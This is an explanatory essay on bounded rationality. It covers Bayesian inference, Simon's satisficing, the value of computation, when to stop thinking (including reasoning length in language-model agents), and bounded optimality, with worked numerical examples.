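# Bounded Rationality and Agents with Limited Resources

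## What perfect inference requires and why real reasoners fall short

Bounded rationality is the study of agents that reason and choose with limited time, memory and information. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced it in 1957. The term now covers work in economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy. All of this work departs from an older view in which a rational agent knows its options, works out everything that follows from its evidence and takes the best action available.

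Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran into the gap between perfect inference and what a working machine can do when he sketched one of the first chess programs. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) aimed for a machine that plays a skilful game. He considered perfect play impractical and merely legal play trivial. Every real reasoner falls somewhere between these two extremes, and describing the range between them requires an exact account of both.

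### Beliefs, choices and policies

The ideal theory treats belief as a matter of degree. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.9 is nearly sure of rain, and an agent that gives it 0.5 is as ready to bet one way as the other. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule fixes the new degree of belief:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the agent's belief in H before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is its belief in H afterwards.

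Suppose a factory machine has a 1% chance of a hidden fault on any given day. A warning light comes on in 90% of faulty machines, but also in 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 machine-days, 100 involve a fault, and the light comes on in 90 of those. The other 9,900 are sound, and the light comes on in 495 of them. So the machine is faulty on 90 of the 585 days when the light comes on, and an agent that sees the light should put the chance of a fault at about 15%. Many people would guess far higher because they forget how rare faults are.

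To choose an action, the agent needs utilities as well as beliefs. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. In the theory, the agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose that stopping the machine for an inspection costs €100 and prevents any breakdown, while running a faulty machine costs €1,000. With the light on, the expected cost of running is about €154, so the agent should stop. With the light off, the chance of a fault is about 0.1% and the expected cost of running is about €1, so the agent should keep the machine running.

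The usual justification for maximising this particular average is a theorem published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. Suppose also that when one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to the agent, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses its preference between them. The theorem shows that such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. It describes the pattern of the agent's choices but leaves open how the agent arrives at them.

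A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to what it does next. Game theorists call it a strategy. In *Game Theory*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir define a strategy for chess as a function from every possible history of the game to the next move, a plan complete enough for a computer to follow. The machine operator's policies are much simpler because the only observation is the light, and the average daily cost of each is easy to work out.

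| Policy | Average daily cost |
| --- | --- |
| Stop only when the light is on | €6.85 |
| Never stop | €10 |
| Toss a coin | €55 |
| Always stop | €100 |
| Stop only when the light is off | €103.15 |

Perfect inference is exact Bayesian updating on all of one's evidence, with every logical consequence of one's beliefs already drawn. An agent that has it and also maximises expected utility follows the policy in the top row. Behaviour is trivial when it does not depend on evidence or goals, as when an agent always does the same thing or chooses at random. The policies in the three middle rows are trivial if the operator would follow them whatever the light showed and whatever a breakdown cost. In Shannon's chess examples, a player numbers the legal moves and always plays the first, or picks one at random.

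The table also shows that trivial behaviour need not be disastrous. Never stopping is nearly as good as the best policy because faults are rare. An agent can do worse than trivial behaviour, as the operator in the bottom row does by responding to the light in exactly the wrong way.

Perfect inference leaves only the prior open. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, a short reference page on AI alignment, also assumes that the agent's prior favours simpler hypotheses, on the grounds that without some such assumption, Bayesian inference hardly constrains what the agent comes to believe.

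### Knowing everything that follows

The definition's requirement about updating looks demanding, but its requirement about logical consequences is harder to imagine meeting. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so an agent certain of some premises has to be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it believes.

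The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the architects of the modern theory, recognized this problem in 1967. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π already settles the digit, so the theory requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Someone who has not done the calculation and gives each digit one chance in ten violates the theory, though it is hard to see what else a sensible person would do. To comply, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage thought that wasteful, and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. He was "inclined to believe" that it would "but unable to demonstrate" it.

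An ideal agent gains nothing from thinking. A chapter of decision-theory lecture notes, also titled *Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which turn is better and then take it. The agent's beliefs already contain the answer, so if computing takes any time or effort, one of the two turns is generally better than sitting down. Such a theory therefore gives no guidance on when a real agent should think harder.

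The statistician I. J. Good proposed getting around Savage's problem by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit of π but does not reveal it. A reasoner can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without breaking any rule of probability. But this uncertainty is about another person's knowledge rather than about π. Later work, such as logical induction, tries to assign probabilities to the unproved statements themselves.

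Chess has the same structure as the π bet. Both players see the whole board, and nothing depends on luck. Exactly one of three things is true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The lecture chapter credits this theorem to Ernst Zermelo in 1913, while Maschler and colleagues credit it to von Neumann. The proof works backwards from finished games, which all have a result. A position one move from the end is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a won game, a loss if every move leads to a lost one, and a draw otherwise. The same reasoning carries back, move by move, to the opening position.

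The rules of chess entail the outcome of perfect play, and an agent that knew everything its beliefs entail would know that outcome before the first move. Shannon described a game between two such "mental giants". They draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw.

Nobody knows whether perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Players have all the information they need to work this out, but not enough computation. Complete tables of perfect play exist only for endings with up to seven pieces. Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

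### Simon's proposal

Economists called the ideal agent in their models economic man. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists what this agent must be able to do. It must specify every possible outcome of every action, assign each outcome a value, and rank them all consistently. It must also either know which outcome will follow from each action or have definite probabilities for the outcomes. Simon claimed that there is "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might perform them better than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to build a theory on that possibility.

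Simon proposed to replace this "global rationality" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. Economists had put the constraints on a choice outside the chooser, in prices, budgets and the moves of rivals. Simon pointed out that part of the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. How fast it can run limits what it can do, and so does how fast it can calculate. A definition of rational choice should take both limits as given. His first attempt at such a definition was satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it.

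Simon also separated two easily confused problems: how an agent should behave given its limits, and how to enlarge its capacities so that it comes closer to the ideal. A faster computer helps with the second problem, but the agent still needs a way to decide what to do with the computer it has.

### Description, advice and standards

Arguments about rationality often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory explains or predicts how agents do reason. A prescriptive theory recommends how they should reason, given their abilities. A normative theory sets the standard for judging their reasoning.

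The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The standard for a correct sum comes from Peano's axioms, a short list of principles that define the natural numbers. No teacher uses the axioms to teach six-year-olds to add, and no psychologist thinks that children add by deriving theorems from them. A good curriculum for children also differs from a good one for adults, although 7 + 5 is 12 for both. But teachers and psychologists both need the standard to tell a correct sum from a mistake.

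Expected utility can also serve as a standard. The lecture chapter *Bounded Rationality* stresses that the principle specifies which acts are rational but not the process that leads to them. Someone can catch a ball by moving so that the angle to it stays within a certain range, without computing its path. Habits and rules of thumb may similarly be good ways to get high expected utility. Although Simon and Good were concerned with the resources that thinking uses, both kept expected utility as the standard in their early writings.

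Philosophers disagree about whether a standard that no one can meet is a proper standard. Christopher Cherniak considered the modest-sounding rule that one should not hold inconsistent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that checking just 140 logically independent beliefs requires going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls the cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to label each belief true or false.) Some philosophers conclude that consistency cannot be a requirement, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Others reply that an ideal without limits can still be something to approximate, like the frictionless surfaces physicists begin with. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists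 later add the friction back, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

Cherniak's number shows that "check all your beliefs against one another" is useless advice. It is a much weaker objection to consistency as a standard, because an inconsistent set of beliefs contains at least one falsehood whether or not anybody has time to find it.

### Four kinds of limit

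Time is the most familiar limit. The lecture chapter gives the example of being offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Hardly anyone would win the money, even though anyone can say "181 and 457" and the answer follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts.

An agent that reasons perfectly can run out of memory even if it has opinions about very few propositions. The probability that two propositions are both true does not in general follow from the probability of each, so an agent with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions may have to store a probability for every combination of true and false. There are 2⁵⁰ such combinations, which is over a quadrillion.

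Simon illustrated the need for information with a person selling a house, who receives offers day by day and has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. To calculate the best acceptance price, the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of how likely each future offer is. Real sellers lack this knowledge, so they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

Even simple observation has limited precision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, human eyes under ideal conditions can tell two wavelengths of light apart only if they differ by at least a few nanometres.

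These limits affect either an agent's evidence or its reasoning. Missing information and blunt senses leave an agent with less evidence, but it could still reason perfectly from what it has. A perfect Bayesian selling a house would be uncertain about future offers too; it would hold a prior over the possible patterns of offers and update it with each bid. Economic man was idealized in both respects, with near-complete knowledge of the world and perfect reasoning. Shortages of time and memory make the reasoning itself fall short. An agent can sometimes save time by using more memory, or save memory by taking more time. Shannon's alternative to searching ahead in chess was a dictionary with the right move for every position, which would reduce the thinking to a single lookup but would need around 10⁴³ entries.

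### One way to be perfect

Under perfect inference, a prior and a body of evidence determine exactly one set of beliefs, although several actions may tie for best, as chess may have several winning strategies. Someone who knows only the probabilities in the factory machine example can predict that the ideal agent will put the chance of a fault at 15.4% when the light is on.

No such recipe exists for an agent that falls short, because it can do so in many ways. One operator ignores how rare faults are and says 90%. Another distrusts the light and stays at 1%. A third tries to recall the last few times the light came on, and a fourth hasn't finished the calculation when the machine breaks. How much an error matters also depends on more than its size. If an inspection costs €100, the operator who believes 90% stops the machine, as the perfect reasoner would, so the error costs nothing. At €200,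 the perfect reasoner keeps the machine running, but that operator stops it and pays about €46 too much on average each time the light comes on. Knowing only that an agent is imperfect, we can therefore predict almost nothing about what it will do. A theory of the middle ground has to specify which departures from the ideal a given limit produces, and which of them an agent with that limit would do best to accept.

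## When to stop searching and thinking

An agent can nearly always look at one more option or think for one more minute, so one with limited time needs a rule for stopping. Simon's rule was satisficing, which he described in 1955 and named a year later.

### Satisficing

An option is good enough for a satisficing agent if it reaches the agent's aspiration level. Simon's house seller, for example, may regard $15,000 as acceptable, so any offer of at least $15,000 is satisfactory and any lower offer is unsatisfactory. One objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon had two answers. Offers often arrive one at a time, so a seller deciding whether to accept $16,000 doesn't have a $25,000 offer to choose instead. And if each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a scale with only two values may be close enough to the seller's preferences.

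When actions have uncertain outcomes, the agent first decides which outcomes would satisfy it, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes. Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. They look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, and once they find one, they don't check whether other moves also win. Simon tried the method on two positions from the middle of a game. Eight further moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by his rough estimate he had to examine fewer than 100. The method works only in games where players can recognise a good share of the won positions as won.

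Satisficing also spares the agent from measuring all its goals on one scale. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without having any rate of exchange between them. That person would need such a rate to maximise, but can satisfice by setting a level for each and accepting a job that meets them all. The economist Reinhard Selten later built a theory on this idea, in which the agent raises or lowers the level for each goal according to what turns out to be feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a similar practice in machine learning, where engineers pick the most accurate classifier among those whose running time and rate of false alarms stay within set limits.

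A fixed aspiration level could be so high that nothing ever meets it, or so low that the agent takes the first option it sees. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture that psychologists such as Kurt Lewin had found that people's aspirations change with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. A falling level also makes the search likely to end. An agent that keeps failing can also widen the set of options it considers. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it widens its search instead of lowering its aspiration level.

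People do seem to search like this, at least in the laboratory. In the choice experiment in Caplin, Dean and Martin's *Search and Satisficing*, most subjects examined options one after another and stopped once an option reached a certain level of value. Changing the decision environment changed both that level and the order in which subjects searched.

### Calculating the best threshold

Many economists took satisficing to be ordinary maximisation with the cost of search included. George Stigler published an influential theory of this kind in 1961, using the purchase of a second-hand car as his example. The buyer keeps looking until the cost of one more look equals the improvement expected from it. This is an optimal stopping problem, which is easy to solve in simple cases.

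Suppose that an agent receives offers one at a time, has to take or refuse each on the spot, and pays a cost c for every offer it sees. An offer exactly at the best threshold should leave the agent indifferent between taking it and paying for another. Lecture slides from Columbia University put the condition as follows, where t is the threshold and f(u) is the probability density of an offer worth u:

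c = ∫ (u − t) f(u) du, over all u above t

The right-hand side is the expected gain from one more offer. If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the next one exceeds t with probability 1 − t, and the average excess when this happens is (1 − t)/2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − t)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives t = 1 − √(2c), so if each offer costs 0.02, the agent should keep searching until it gets an offer of at least 0.8.

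| Threshold | Average number of offers seen | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.01 |

An agent that satisfices with an aspiration level of 0.8 behaves exactly like the optimal searcher, and one that settles for 0.5 still does fairly well. This helps explain why economists thought the two theories were the same.

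Simon knew about the equivalence. The appendix to his 1955 paper derives the lowest price a house seller should accept on a given day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing optimally afterwards. But he did not think satisficing amounted to this calculation. He complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". The formula requires the distribution of offers, which real sellers don't have, and the cost of searching, which they seldom know. An aspiration level requires no estimate of what further search would cost or bring. Simon allowed that aspiration levels which adapt to experience might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search, but he cared more that an agent could use them with little information and a reasonable amount of calculation.

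An agent that uses the threshold of 0.8 calculated above will search forever if offers never exceed 0.7, in which case the right threshold is about 0.53. A simpler agent starts by demanding 0.9 and lowers its demand by 0.1 after each offer it rejects, so it always finishes. When offers run up to 1, it averages 0.74 after costs, compared with a best possible 0.80. When they run up to 0.7, it averages 0.43, compared with a best possible 0.53. A perfect Bayesian agent would do better in the long run by learning from each offer, but finding the best policy for that problem takes far more computation than lowering the demand by a fixed amount.

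This example fits the conclusion of *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research. The survey describes two literatures whose researchers largely ignore each other's work. The first covers problems in which the agent knows the options, outcomes and probabilities. Satisficing can then be compared with the optimum, and it typically falls short. The second covers problems in which nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or in which no computer can find the best option, as in chess. Satisficing can do better than more complex strategies on these problems.

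An agent can also optimise and satisfice at once. Simon and three colleagues wanted a rule for how much a factory should produce when demand fluctuates. The exact problem was too hard to solve, so they assumed that every cost was a quadratic function. This made the best rule a simple linear formula that needed only the average of expected sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory but satisfactory at best for the real one.

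### The value of a computation

Offers bring an agent new evidence, while thinking only works out what its existing evidence implies. Thinking also takes time, and Good had pointed out by 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. He later distinguished "type I" rationality, which means maximising expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

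To meet the second standard, an agent has to estimate the value of a computation before doing it. This value is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the value of the time and other resources the computation uses. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program could use such values to decide which lines to examine, and J. E. Matheson published the general idea in the same year.

Suppose that option A is worth 5 for certain, and that option B is worth either 0 or 8 with equal chance. B is worth 4 on average, so an agent that has to choose now should take A. Now suppose that a calculation would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the answer is 8 and the agent switches to B; otherwise it keeps A. The agent can then expect (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 instead of 5, a gain of 1.5, so it should do the calculation if the time and other resources required are worth less than 1.5.

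The calculation is valuable only because it might change the agent's choice. If B were worth 0 or 4, the calculation would remove just as much doubt about B, but the agent would choose A either way, so it would be worth nothing. An imperfect calculation can still be useful. If it is right about B 80% of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected worth to 6.4, and the calculation is worth 0.7. If it is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected worth to 4.8, which is still below A's 5. The agent would ignore that result, so it should skip the calculation.

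In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a method for controlling search in game-playing programs. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of their book *Do the Right Thing*, they treated computations as actions with expected values. These values depend on how much time passes and on the difference between the action the agent ends up taking and the one it favoured before. The method works only if some computations are predictably more useful than others.

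The full definition of a computation's value is hard to apply. *Learning to select computations* (2017) includes in that value the benefit of continuing optimally after the computation, minus the cost of all the thinking involved. Russell and Wefald used a shortcut in which the agent treats each available computation as if it were its last. The agent estimates how good its choice would be after the computation, subtracts the cost, and compares the result with acting at once. If no computation is better than acting at once, the agent stops thinking and acts.

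This one-step estimate can fail badly. Suppose B is worth 8 if two hidden facts match and 0 if they don't, and each fact is as likely to be true as false. Working out each fact takes 0.2 off the agent's total. Knowing only one fact leaves the chance of a match at one half, so each calculation looks worthless and the one-step agent takes A, which is worth 5. An agent that works out both facts can take B when they match and A when they don't, which averages 6.5, or 6.1 after subtracting 0.4 for the two calculations.

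The problem is common outside this artificial example. Suppose the agent can repeat the calculation that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. One result favouring B isn't enough to make the agent switch to B, but two are, because they raise B's expected worth to about 5.5. Running the calculation twice is worth 0.14 before subtracting for the resources used, while running it once is worth nothing. Changing a well-founded opinion often takes several pieces of evidence, so an agent that considers only the next piece will decide not to gather any.

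### Thinking as a series of decisions

The remedy is to plan the thinking itself. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat it as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choices made step by step. The state of the process is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent can either run another computation, which costs c, or stop. If it stops, it takes the action that currently looks best and receives that action's expected utility. A policy for thinking therefore has the value

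V = E[ max μᵢ − cN ]

where N is the number of computations the agent ends up running and μᵢ is the expected utility of action i when it stops.

An agent can find the best policy by working backwards, as in the proof that chess has a definite outcome. In the example with two hidden facts, an agent that knows both can expect 6.5. An agent that knows one can stop and get 5, or work out the other and expect 6.3, so it should continue. At the start, when it knows neither, it can stop and get 5 or compute and expect 6.1. The first calculation is worthwhile because the agent will go on to do the second, which the one-step estimate leaves out.

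Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues. An agent that follows the rule may therefore stop too early but never thinks for too long. They also prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, this limit is 1.5/0.2, or 7.5.

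That limit applies only to the average, and an optimal agent may use more resources on a particular decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance. The agent can simulate the second option. Its beliefs depend only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures, and if each simulation uses few enough resources, it should continue until this difference reaches 2 in either direction. But a success and a failure cancel out, leaving the agent with its original beliefs and the same reasons to continue. Starting from a tie, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3), so the agent is still undecided after ten simulations about 1.7% of the time. The paper's introduction claims that an optimal policy can "compute forever", but its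 theorem shows that the agent eventually stops with probability 1.

Other problems do have a fixed limit. If the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the agent never needs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. When c is 0.01, the limit is 22.

Which option an agent should investigate also depends on the other options available. In one of the paper's examples, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance. Learning the true value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is very low, the agent should investigate the first option. If it is 1, the agent should begin with the second, because it can take the third option if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. A method that scores each option separately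 could not produce this reversal.

Hay and colleagues used these ideas to improve a program for the board game Go. Go programs at the time chose moves by simulating many games from the current position. A popular method called UCT selected which moves to simulate, using rules designed for choosing among gambling machines. A gambler pays for every pull and so has good reason to avoid machines that look poor, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and a weak-looking move may be worth simulating again if it could turn out to be the best. The gambling rules also don't include a way to decide when to stop. The new version estimated upper bounds on the value of further simulations for each candidate move, stopped when the largest fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn on a small 9 × 9 board,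 it won 64% of its games against the UCT version of the same program. The experimenters chose the threshold that won most often, so this figure may somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The advantage was largest with an intermediate number of simulations per turn, because stopping early was risky when there were few, and saving extra simulations for later added little when there were already very many.

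The theory covers only the choice among the moves available now. Deeper in the tree, where simulations improve an estimate rather than pick a move, the program still used UCT. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) starts from this restriction and proposes a probabilistic model of the whole search tree, so that the same kind of planning can apply throughout.

### The regress objection

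In all of these methods, the agent estimates the value of thinking before it thinks, but making the estimate is itself thinking and also uses resources. It seems that the agent should first decide whether the estimate is worth making, and before that whether this decision is worth making, and so on. Savage may have had something like this in mind when he suspected that allowing for the resources that thinking uses would lead to paradox.

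The objection comes in two versions. One is that the agent can never begin, because every step needs approval from an earlier step. This isn't a serious problem for real agents, because an agent can follow a rule at some level without first working out whether to follow it, as every computer program does.

The other version concerns the effort of deciding what to compute. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. Suppose the calculation about option B reduces the agent's payoff by 1.4, leaving an average net gain of 0.1, and working out this gain reduces the payoff by another 0.2. The agent would have done better to take A immediately, but it could only discover this by doing the work. The encyclopedia article *Satisficing Behavior* makes the same point about people. They settle for "good enough" because their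 brains are limited, and the same limits apply to calculating when to stop searching instead.

A fixed rule keeps this overhead small. Fixed rules work particularly well with anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever somebody interrupts them and improve it if they get more time. A chess program can look one move ahead, then two, then three, always keeping the best move from the last search it completed. Suppose tests show that the answer to some problem is typically worth 5 after one second, 7.5 after two, 8.75 after three and 9.4 after four. If each second of delay reduces that value by 1, the program should stop after three, since the fourth adds only about 0.6. The designer can store this three-second limit in the program, which then only has to check a clock. The rule's weakness is that it gives easy and hard problems the same three seconds.

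An agent can learn a rule for when to stop thinking by trying different ways of rationing its thought on many problems and keeping what works. It then does most of its reasoning about how to reason before a new problem arrives. Russell and Wefald developed a method of this general kind, which does parts of the calculation in advance so that a program can quickly estimate the value of a computation. The work of preparation is spread over many decisions. If it takes 1,000 units of computation and the rule saves 0.3 units per decision, the agent breaks even after about 3,300 decisions. If the agent moves to a different environment before then, it may never save as much computation as it used, and the rule may make it stop at the wrong times.

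Russell and Subramanian propose that the designer choose a whole program in advance, judged by how well it performs across all the situations it will meet, instead of seeking the best deliberation for each decision. Under this standard, called bounded optimality, any time the program spends managing its own thinking counts as part of its running time. Finding the program may be very difficult for the designer, but the agent doesn't have to do it while making decisions.

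I think the regress objection shows that an agent can't justify all of its thinking by further thinking, but it doesn't show that rules for rationing thought are useless. Whether a particular rule saves more thinking than it requires is an empirical question, and the rule used in the Go program did.

### Reasoning length in language models

Large language models have made deciding when to stop thinking an expensive practical problem. Many now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) cites earlier analyses of "overthinking", in which extra reasoning used more tokens without improving the answers and sometimes made them worse.

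In principle, developers can train a model to economise by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a penalty for each token, which corresponds to c. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of one from 60% to 70%. The extra reasoning raises the expected reward only if the penalty is less than 0.0001 per token. Developers don't have to tell the model which questions are easy, because training favours whatever stopping habits earn the most reward across the training questions. The result is a learned rule in the sense above, with the same risk on unfamiliar questions.

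In 2016, Alex Graves described a mechanism that lets a neural network learn when to halt. More recent systems make this choice for whole tasks or steps. Ares, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2026, selects a level of reasoning effort for each step of an agent's work. According to Yin and Feng, in the best case it used 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. BoundaryRouter, also from 2026, chooses between having a model answer a query directly and starting a full agent with tools.

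Yin and Feng's own method, E3, is a procedure for running an agent rather than for training a model. Their opening example is an agent that has to replace one icon on a web page with another already in the project. It may spend several minutes rereading the icon library and reviewing the site's structure before changing two lines. Under E3, the agent first estimates which files, tools and steps the task needs. It then tries the smallest plan that could work, checks the result, and widens its search only if the check fails. Simon described a similar widening of options after a failure.

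The experiment tested E3 on 121 simulated editing tasks, ranging from changes in one file to changes across a whole code repository. It measured resource use by combining time, tokens, tool calls and the number of files read. E3 and the strongest baseline both completed every task, but E3's resource use was 85% lower and it used 91% fewer tokens. The saving in resources was 16% in a more demanding comparison, with an agent that already adapted how much material it retrieved. The simulator held the agent's ability to make each edit constant, so the experiment measured only how much material different policies gather.

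Yin and Feng also ran a test in which a live model, GPT-4o, edited a real open-source library, and they graded each change with the library's own test suite. The agents without E3 still read more than they needed to, though by less than in the simulator, and E3 was the leanest and fastest policy at a comparable success rate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. The method also depends on having a quick and reliable check, such as a test suite. An agent can safely start with too little effort if it will find out that it has failed. Without such a check, it has to judge for itself whether more thought would change its answer.

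## The best program for a given machine

An agent's designer chooses what the agent computes and in what order, as well as the rule for when it stops thinking. Bounded optimality compares the whole program with every other program the same machine can run. The web page *Bounded optimality* traces the idea to a paper that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz presented in 1987. Russell and Subramanian turned it into a formal definition and built some simple programs that provably meet it.

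### From actions to programs

An agent function is a policy in which doing nothing counts as an action, because time passes while the agent thinks. The architecture is the machine, which at each time step runs the program a little further, updates its memory and produces an action. A program running on an architecture produces an agent function, and the same program produces a different function on a faster machine because its answers come sooner.

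A function is feasible for a machine if some program produces it on that machine. This is much stricter than being computable, which requires only that some program eventually gives the right output. A chess program that searched every continuation would eventually find the best move, but in a tournament it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian note that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

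They can now state the old standard and the new one side by side:

perfectly rational: f* = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

bounded optimal: l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

E is a set of environments with a probability for each, V is the resulting average utility, and "argmax" means the function or program that makes V largest. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not represent it.

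Usually no program produces f* on a real machine, but l* always exists, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must score highest. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number about 20 million digits long. One or more of these programs has the best expected result against a fixed population of chess grandmasters under tournament rules, but nobody knows which. The best program will probably blunder in some positions where a longer search would have found the right move, because a program that searched longer there would lose more elsewhere.

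The definition also avoids the regress of thinking about thinking, because any time a program spends managing its own thinking delays its actions and so already lowers V. Whatever its method, a program meets the definition if it scores at least as well as every other program on the machine.

### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. It has three procedures for recommending an action. The quick one takes 2 seconds, and its recommendation is worth 0.2 on average. The medium one takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time is up, the agent follows the recommendation of the best procedure that has finished, and gets nothing if none has.

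If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is always the single best procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds available, the agent should run the medium procedure and get 0.5. If it ran the quick one first, the medium one wouldn't finish until second 7, and the agent would get only 0.2.

Suppose instead that there is no deadline, but each second of running time reduces the net value of a procedure by c. Its net value is then its quality minus c times its running time. At c = 0.05, this is 0.10 for the quick procedure, 0.25 for the medium one and 0.35 for the slow one. All three produce 0.1 units of quality per second, so the slow procedure is best whenever c is below 0.1. Above that, all three have negative net value and the agent shouldn't run any of them.

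Lists become useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it arrives. If the agent runs all three procedures in order, the quick one finishes at second 2 and the medium one at second 7. The slow one would finish at second 14, after the latest possible deadline. The deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7 with probability 0.5 and between seconds 7 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the program's expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

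The last column of the table applies the same formula to a deadline that also averages 5 seconds but follows an exponential distribution. Such a deadline is equally likely to arrive in the next second no matter how long the agent has already waited.

| Program | Deadline uniform over 0 to 10 s | Exponential deadline, average 5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.134 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.184 |
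| Slow | 0.21 | 0.173 |
| Quick, medium | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| Quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.217 |
| Medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.202 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.220 |

With the uniform deadline, four programs tie. Russell and Subramanian give "quick, medium" as their example of an optimal sequence, but running the medium procedure alone does as well. Running the quick one first gives the agent an answer worth 0.2 between seconds 2 and 5, when it would otherwise have none, but delays the medium answer from second 5 to second 7. With these numbers, the gain and the loss are both 0.06.

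The exponential deadline breaks the tie. It is more often very early, which favours having a quick answer ready, and it is occasionally late enough for even the slow procedure to finish. The full sequence is now best, scoring 20% more than the best single procedure.

A perfectly rational agent would immediately act on an answer at least as good as the slow procedure's, so it would earn at least 0.7 with either deadline. That figure doesn't help a designer choose which of the seven programs to install.

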